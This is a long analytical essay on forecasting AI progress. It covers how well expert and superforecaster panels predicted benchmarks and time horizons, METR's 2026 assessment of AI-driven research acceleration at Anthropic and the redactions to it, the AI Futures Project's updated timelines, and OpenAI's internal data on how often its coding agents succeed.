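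The panel's next relevant survey took place in April and May 2026, when the 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

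The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's original trend. But when the institute asked what year an AI would manage eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes only 2.4 doublings, so the experts' date implies nearly two years per doubling. If the usual ratio between 80% and 50% horizons still holds, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours, and agents may already have reached the milestone the experts expected in 2030.

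### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared what several groups had predicted with what had happened, his own predictions included. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, in that things they expected within six months took between six and 18. These are some of the results from his review and the institute's panel:

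| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | Experts: 14% | 33% soon after the survey |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
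| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Cotra's median was also halfway between them, and Greenblatt's 170 days was a similar compromise. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. The same amount of progress that raises a score from 2 to 4 per cent can later raise it from 10 to 20, but he had tended to expect 12.

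Because the review came before the forecasts' deadline, it makes the record look a little more skewed towards underestimates than it is. The best result to date can only rise, so a forecast for December can prove too low in May but can't prove too high until December is over. Todd's own prediction that leading AI companies would earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may still turn out too high, and Anthropic's expectation of what it calls powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 may turn out too early. Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by then at about 6 per cent in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

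Even so, early scoring can't explain the gap between a FrontierMath result of 94 per cent and a forecast of 32. But most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right, so the record doesn't show AI changing everything faster than people thought.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her stated probabilities imply. About 80% of the events she calls 80% likely should happen, and her 80% intervals should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. Half of the outcomes should fall above her medians. If far more than half do, her medians are too low. If outcomes fall outside her intervals too often on both sides, the intervals are too narrow.

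The AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked 421 people at the turn of 2025 to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Cotra came third. Some of the participants also gave 80% intervals, and Epoch AI counted how many contained the outcome:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
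| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

This record is much better than that of the large panels. On average across the five benchmarks, 81 per cent of the intervals contained the outcome. The median forecasts were very close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. On Cybench, many respondents had reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The participants were mostly young AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to do every human job better and more cheaply by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no more accurately than the rest.

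Respondents did worst on revenue, which they greatly underestimated. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure still gives only about $19 billion.

Less specialised forecasters can do much worse. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for a range they were 90% sure would contain an off-the-shelf AI system's percentile rank against human entrants in a major programming contest by 2027. Anyone unsure could have answered "between 0 and 100 per cent". Instead, so many readers chose narrow ranges in different places that at most half of the readers can be right, whatever the result.

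### How many misses there really are

Suppose a forecaster's medians are too low on eight questions out of eight. If the questions were unrelated, a forecaster with no bias would do that once in 256 tries. But questions about AI benchmarks are closely related. One new model can raise the record on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks in the same week, and Epoch AI notes that scores on the AI Digest's benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability. If each pair of *n* results has a correlation of ρ, they tell us about as much about a forecaster's bias as this number of independent results:

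*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · ρ)

Eight questions with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent questions. Eight misses in the same direction are therefore no more surprising than a coin landing heads twice.

Adding forecasters doesn't add much evidence either. When experts, superforecasters, the public and Todd all underestimate the result on the same benchmark, their errors reflect a single surprise. In the AI Digest's table, a single number likewise determined whether 149 people's intervals for RE-Bench were right. The most useful evidence comes from forecasts made at different times about different advances.

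### An earlier centre or a wider range

By that standard, the case against the large panels is fairly strong. The 2022 tournament came before ChatGPT, and its participants missed the rise of language models. The late 2025 panel missed a separate jump in coding, and the spring 2026 panel again expected the slower trend in time horizons. These errors have something in common, but they span four years and several kinds of technical advance. Such panels' forecasts of AI's measured abilities should therefore be centred earlier, and the recent trend is a better centre than a date that assumes growth will suddenly slow.

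For specialists, the record supports a smaller shift. Cotra, Greenblatt and Todd all gave the long-run trend too much weight, but their mistakes were so similar that they count as little more than one piece of evidence. In 2025 the AI Digest's participants did not consistently forecast benchmark results too high or too low, and Lifland and Kokotajlo found progress slower than in *AI 2027*. Forecasters can also overcorrect. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 per cent too low before o3's result in December 2024 and about 10 per cent too high after it.

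Specialists have more reason to widen their ranges, especially for quantities they have no good record of forecasting, such as revenue, and for measurements near the limit of what a task suite can measure. Cotra's 60 per cent range in January went from 15 to 40 hours, while the top of METR's interval for a single existing model soon afterwards was twelve times the bottom. A range for what METR will report has to allow for both measurement error and surprises in progress, either of which can raise or lower the result.

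The case for an earlier central date is also weaker for forecasts about ordinary work than for forecasts about benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons, projected from the Epoch Capabilities Index, with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A panel whose forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was years too late could therefore still be about right, or even too early, in predicting when a company can do without its programmers.

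## METR's 2026 finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

Most of the forecasts described so far assume that a past trend will continue at the same pace. If AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI, each advance brings the next one sooner, and these forecasts put distant milestones too late. On 5 November 2026 METR published evidence that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and guessed that AI was now the main reason. Five days later the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward to 2027.

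### Why feedback makes a straight line late

Suppose a milestone lies 60 points away on a capability index that has been rising by 15 points a year. A straight-line forecast puts it four years away. But if every 15 points of progress make AI research 25 per cent faster, the first 15 points take a year, the next 15 take 0.8 years, and the last two sets of 15 take 0.64 and 0.51 years. The milestone arrives after just under three years. Refitting the line as results come in reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. After the first year the index is rising by 18.75 points a year, so a new line puts the milestone 2.4 years away, but the remaining 45 points will take less than two years.

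Research also gets harder over time because researchers find the easy improvements first. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that growth in staff and computing power used to offset this, which kept progress roughly steady. To hold a faster pace, a company needs research effort to grow faster too. Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if better AI adds effort more quickly than new ideas get harder to find. The AI 2027 models included this feedback, but its strength was a guess.

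### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR wanted to estimate AI R&D acceleration, which is how many times faster AI progress runs than its historical rate, and how much of that acceleration comes from AI's own research work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

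The data also included scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR called this access unprecedented. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes, however, that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

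### From 15 points a year to 29

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the finding, METR's graph shows the score of Anthropic's models rising by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since then. METR estimates the ratio of the two rates at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

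That interval assumes one way of building the index. When METR tried others, mainly by changing how it estimated the difficulty of the questions, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. These estimates matter because the best models have nearly saturated many older benchmarks, so their scores depend on newer ones. If an analyst judges the new benchmarks to be much harder than the old ones, models that do well on them score higher on the index and recent growth looks faster.

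The ratio also depends on how fast Anthropic was improving before the break. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and if progress was unusually slow in that period, an ordinary pace afterwards would look like a speed-up. METR lists this among the ways it could be wrong. Overall, it judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgment to most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment.

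### Computing power and the 80 per cent

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from training models with more computation, because the amount of training computation had not started to grow faster. But it thinks factors besides AI probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. METR guesses that by October 2026 perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI.

In interviews, one researcher said that coding an idea and running the experiment used to take a day or two, and that they now try several ideas to see which work. Some researchers hand ten ideas at once to agents. Others use AI to monitor experiments or to take measurements that once took too much effort. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

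However, companies use computing power for experiments as well as training, and a researcher with twice as many chips can test more ideas even without help from AI. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that computing power for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but later changed position. Hiring is another possible cause, mentioned by two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment, one of whom thought it was the biggest factor.

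### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the outset that Anthropic used this right to remove "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could name the kinds of evidence removed, which include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

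Outside readers can check the 1.9 figure against a published graph of AECI scores, or at least redraw the trend lines, but they can't rerun the internal benchmarks. The public version omits most of the case for the 80 per cent figure and the evidence that training computation didn't cause the speed-up. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. One employee's favoured explanation appears only as a "redacted non-AI factor", so readers can't tell what the main rival explanation was.

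An earlier case shows how much private evidence can add to a public statement. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, the central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

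METR's judgment deserves some weight because it saw the redacted evidence and had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future by criticising the redactions. Publishing the redacted evidence in full might not settle the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

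### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra's argument for this starts from effective compute, the product of software efficiency and training computation. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add:

*g* = *g*ₛ + *g*ₜ

Here *g*ₛ is the growth rate of software efficiency and *g*ₜ that of training computation. If each used to make up half of the total growth rate *g*, and *g* doubles while *g*ₜ stays the same, *g*ₛ has to triple. If *g*ₛ used to make up two-thirds, it has to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

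Research effort is only one input to better software, since researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computation matter equally, so software progresses at a rate proportional to the square root of their product. If experimental computation stays on its old path, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas have also been getting harder to find at the faster pace for several months, which further raises the labour required. Cotra estimates a labour uplift of perhaps 10 times, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times with their internal models.

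In August Kokotajlo had put coding uplift at 2. A tenfold uplift for research as a whole is much harder to achieve, because any part of the job that AI doesn't speed up soon takes most of the time. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the uplift is:

*u* = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f* / *s*)

An AI that does 80 per cent of the work 30 times as fast gives an overall uplift of only 4.4 times. To reach 10 times, it has to do about 93 per cent of the work at that speed. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important work by itself. Researchers can partly overcome this limit by doing more of the work that AI speeds up, such as running extra experiments, but those need computing power.

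This makes Tadepalli's objection more important. On Cotra's assumptions, if Anthropic had twice as much computing power for experiments as its old trend implied, the labour uplift needed would halve, from 9 to 4.5 in the high case. A smaller uplift is easier to believe, but it would also mean that AI accounts for less of the acceleration.

Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the uplift from public data alone. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code is of the same quality and no wordier than before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with this analysis. Even if it is right, an estimate of more than 2x is far from confirming an uplift of 10x.

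### The forecast of 10 November

The AI Futures Project converted METR's two estimates into a single AI-attributable acceleration. If progress runs at *v* times its historical rate and AI causes a share *q* of the increase, AI alone accounts for a pace of:

*a* = 1 + *q* · (*v* − 1)

If *v* is 1.9 and *q* is 80 per cent, *a* is 1.72. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The table shows how *a* changes with other values from METR's assessment, and if only half of the increase is due to AI.

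| Pace relative to history | Basis | If AI causes 50% of the increase | If AI causes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | Low end of the interval | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | Central estimate | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 | High end of the interval | 1.9 | 2.4 |

In the team's reconstruction of *AI 2027*, acceleration attributable to AI reaches 1.7 in about April 2027, so Anthropic would be five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the team's most aggressive model, using Kokotajlo's parameters, had put the chance of a figure that high in November 2026 at under 4 per cent. Other forecasters had also expected less, and according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

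Lifland and colleagues then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the uplift that each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
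| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first, second and fourth methods leave out further speed-ups from automation, so if those speed-ups are real, the methods' dates should be too late. But the self-reports behind the fourth method may be exaggerated, which would make its date too early.

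The team got the February 2027 date by filtering the possible histories that the AI Futures Model generates. They kept those in which AI-attributable acceleration was 1.7 in November 2026, and took the median arrival date. In the typical remaining history, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the team also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November is slower than in most of the histories kept by the first filter.

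Filtering treats 1.7 as an established fact, although the table above gives values from 1.2 to 2.4. It also relies on histories that were very unlikely under the model. Someone who gave a speed-up of 1.7 or more a 4 per cent chance would need evidence 24 times as likely under a speed-up of that size as under a smaller one just to reach even odds. A guess based partly on redacted evidence may not be that strong. The forecasters did not have to accept their model's 4 per cent, but if the model was so wrong about November 2026, its implications for February 2027 are less trustworthy. They looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion.

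The team's final forecasts don't depend on February. All its members now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, gave even odds that one would arrive before 2029. The team published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

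They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's assessment supports this much less directly. Tadepalli points out that people who expect slow progress often accept that AI may automate AI research, but think other fields will hold AI back, for example because companies lack data from them. Faster research at Anthropic doesn't help settle whether other fields will hold AI back.

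### One company, or one larger model

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR's time horizons are a rough check on the lower figure. When AECI rises steadily, the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, so if the rise became 1.4 times as fast, a doubling time of 131 days would shrink to 94. In November, METR estimated a doubling time of about 110 days. That suggests progress across the industry has sped up, but by much less than a factor of two, although a trend line fitted over several years would partly hide a recent change.

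*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, offers a different explanation, that Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. The best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI also found acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to those models. Anthropic's own scores didn't speed up until late 2025, but did so by about the same factor, so each company's pace has doubled once. Nobody credits the first doubling to coding agents, which were still too weak. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, but readers can't see its reasons.

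The acceleration could also be partly a single jump. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its Opus models. A larger model can raise the score once without making the next improvement come sooner, and two trend lines fitted across a jump will show a steeper slope after it. To test this, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*. Even with a jump at Mythos, the later points needed a line 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after the first Mythos model. Mowshowitz likewise argues that the public models could fit a jump with no change in slope, but the unreleased models rule this out.

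A forecast depends most on how fast models improve after the jump to Mythos. If the old pace was 15 points a year, the next year would bring 29 points on METR's estimate, about 24 on dprkay's, and only 15 if that jump explains all of the apparent acceleration. The Opus models alone improved at almost 35 points a year, which a jump to a larger model family can't directly explain. But they may have been catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs, and that effect would end once they caught up. dprkay guesses that the acceleration was a factor of about 1.5 for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2.

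### Why loss and capability scores disagree

In November OpenAI published a second kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is lower when the model gives a higher probability to each token, or piece of text, that actually comes next:

*L* = −(1 / *N*) · Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ)

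Here *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th of *N* tokens. OpenAI measured the loss on part of its codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR post of 24 November, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The factor is between four and ten, depending on the fit.

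This sharp break has a more ordinary explanation than AI speeding up research, so it supports METR's finding less strongly than it seems to. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. On this account, recent progress looks faster than it is because the years before it were slow. The published figures fit this account, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also mentions doubts about the measurement, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, which can change the loss, and because there is little test data.

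Neither ECI nor METR's own index, the METR Capability Index, shows a matching speed-up in February 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation, which Megan Kinniment and two colleagues at METR proposed as a hypothesis in an unfinished note on 5 December. Under this hypothesis, models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning before an answer. Training can improve that skill while barely changing pretraining loss, and both indexes let models write as much as they need. OpenAI's progress could then have come mainly from reasoning in some years and from pretraining in others, while the combined score rose steadily.

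*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of progress that pretraining loss does not measure. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. At 15 points a year, that 22-point gain is about a year and a half of progress.

Pretraining loss also offers a way to test nostalgebraist's explanation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. If the late arrival of reinforcement learning were the only cause of Anthropic's acceleration, the company's loss should have kept falling at the old rate. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published its loss curve on 4 December, and METR thinks the loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.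 Late reinforcement learning is therefore probably not the whole explanation. But larger models also have lower loss, so the curve can't separate the effect of AI's help with research from that of the move to Mythos.

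## OpenAI's agents on real research tasks

Benchmark scores and time horizons come from tasks built for testing. If agents did equally well at ordinary work, a forecaster could take the date of human-level autonomy almost directly from the trend. OpenAI has published the most detailed evidence on whether they do, measuring how often agents succeed at jobs its own researchers give them. In October 2026, the agents finished a little under half of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours without help. By then, the best public models could finish tasks in METR's suite that would take a person about a working week.

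### The automated research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 the company announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had met the goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

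The definition is less demanding than its name suggests. It sets no minimum success rate, and it allows a person to choose the task, define it and step in when the agent goes wrong. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas and results to pursue.

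To get these figures, OpenAI had an AI agent classify researchers' conversations with their coding agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and looked for evidence of how the task turned out. According to the LessWrong discussion *Research acceleration*, OpenAI sampled 2 per cent of the conversations from January to July. It left out every task whose outcome remained uncertain. This probably makes the agents look better than they are, because they tend to be weakest at tasks where success is hard to verify.

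### Success without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed on 18 November with an updated method and a stricter measure, success without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
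| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success depended as much on the type of work as on its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded at 79 per cent of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but at only 25 per cent of requests to write the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

The success rates cover only work that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI cautioned that those choices may have changed, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone. For example, if researchers divided their requests evenly between monitoring and serving code, agents would succeed 52 per cent of the time at the rates above. If researchers then learned what agents are good at and made 70 per cent of their requests about monitoring, the average would rise to 63 per cent with no improvement in the agents. But OpenAI's September data suggest that researchers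 delegated longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, in which case the agents improved by more than the table shows.

Agents that succeed less than half the time can still be very useful. Asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the agents. This implies that six people with agents are worth about ten without them, an uplift of 1.7. Kokotajlo's August forecast had assumed a coding uplift of 2.

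METR's logistic curve, drawn through the two time bands, turns these percentages into rough horizons. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the bands, the curve gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizons are sensitive to small changes in the results because they lie far below the shortest task in either band. If agents had completed 48 instead of 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, the 80% horizon would have been 26 minutes. For comparison with a research intern, the curve implies that agents working without help would finish a 24-hour job, or three working days, about one time in six.

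### Naam's calculation

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share METR's graph to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. Naam then put a number on the difference and used OpenAI's figures to argue that the graph is badly misleading about real work.

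He converted models' ECI scores into 80% horizons on METR's scale, then divided each result by the 80% horizon that a company had found in its own work. Comparing the two horizons for the same model gave ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. He also estimated that the best model from any company on 1 September had a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

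Those ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The curve through OpenAI's two time bands gives 16 minutes, so 12 is plausible. If the ratio of 33 is also based on a 12-minute horizon, the matching horizon on METR's scale is 6.6 hours.

The ratio depends partly on the choice of an 80% success rate. At 50%, a working week on METR's suite compares with 2.2 hours at OpenAI, and the gap shrinks to a factor of 18. The gap is smaller because the success rate falls more gradually with task length at OpenAI than on METR's suite, so OpenAI's 50% horizon is much longer than its 80% horizon.

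### The index, Anthropic's lead and impossible tasks

One of the three objections Naam discusses is that ECI might be the wrong index to use. The conversion from ECI to hours is sensitive to small differences in the score. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If horizons double every 3.6 to 4.3 months, each doubling corresponds to only four or five points. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single model, o1-mini, is five points wide, or about one doubling. But to produce a ratio of 33 by mistake, ECI would have to overrate the models by 21 to 25 points, which is at least a year and a half of progress.

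METR's own measurements support the ratio of 33 without relying on ECI. A working week at 50% success corresponds to seven to ten hours at 80%, or 35 to 50 times Naam's 12 minutes. The ratio of 133 is less certain, because an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours, several times longer than the working week reported for public models in November.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could explain the difference between Naam's two ratios for OpenAI, since the larger is about four times the smaller, which amounts to two doublings, or about seven months of progress. It can't explain the ratio of 33, because that comparison uses one company's model on both sides. For the objection to apply there, Anthropic's models would also have to be better at applying their benchmark skills to real work. Outsiders have little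 evidence on this, because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment and, as Naam complains, has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

The possibility that some tasks are impossible does more damage to Naam's argument. A researcher may ask for something that no one could do from the instructions given, or that needs a permission the agent doesn't have. METR can remove broken tasks from its suite, but nobody filters the requests that researchers type. If a share *z* of requests is impossible, the success curve becomes:

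*p* = (1 − *z*) · σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *h* is the 50% horizon on the tasks that can be done. The next table applies this formula to OpenAI's two time bands and gives the 80% horizon on the tasks that can be done. The last column compares that horizon with eight hours, which is roughly the 80% horizon on METR's suite.

| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Doubling time | Gap in October |
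|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 29 times |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months | 18 times |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months | 11 times |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 77 minutes | 4 months | 6 times |

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The table shows how much this growth rate depends on *z*. If three requests in ten are impossible, agents cannot succeed 80 per cent of the time on the whole set however good they become, and the apparent 80% horizon stops growing. On the possible tasks it would have doubled about every four months, close to METR's trend. A share of 30 per cent may well be too high, but even 10 per cent halves the doubling time. A gap remains in every row.

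### Whose hours count

METR and OpenAI may also be counting different people's hours. METR's times come from contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers when Kwa and colleagues compared them on METR's own code. OpenAI's time bands are estimates of human effort, and if they refer to its own researchers, the estimate for the same job would be much lower. At METR's ratio, a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 2.2 hours would take a contractor 11 to 40 hours, and the top of that range matches the working week on METR's suite. Ordinary errors in METR's human times are too small to explain the gap, since ErnestScribbler found that they change horizons by a factor of about 2.3.

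This comparison uses only a few issues from one organisation. METR also writes many of its tasks to be self-contained, so an insider would have less of an advantage on them than on a real codebase. Still, the comparison suggests a less dramatic reading of Naam's result. An agent starts each job much like a new contractor, and a task that takes an experienced colleague an afternoon may take a newcomer a week. For a forecast of when a company could do without its programmers, the relevant measure is how long a task takes the experienced colleague.

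### Judgment, freelance projects and research taste

OpenAI's figures cover one company and one kind of work. METR's November update adds tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rated models from a year ago "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", so a design can apparently reach METR's bar without being one that its staff would use. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish. Researchers can't calculate a doubling time from verbal ratings, and they have to read every answer.

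Results on freelance work are more encouraging. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 real paid projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. People judged whether a client would accept each result as at least equal to a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

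The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. If success rates fall with task length about as steeply as on METR's tasks, a 41.3 per cent success rate corresponds to a 50% horizon of seven or eight hours, and a 21 per cent rate to two or three hours. Astra's result is therefore close to the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's internal data. The agreement may be partly luck, since the conversion is crude and few of the projects resemble AI research.

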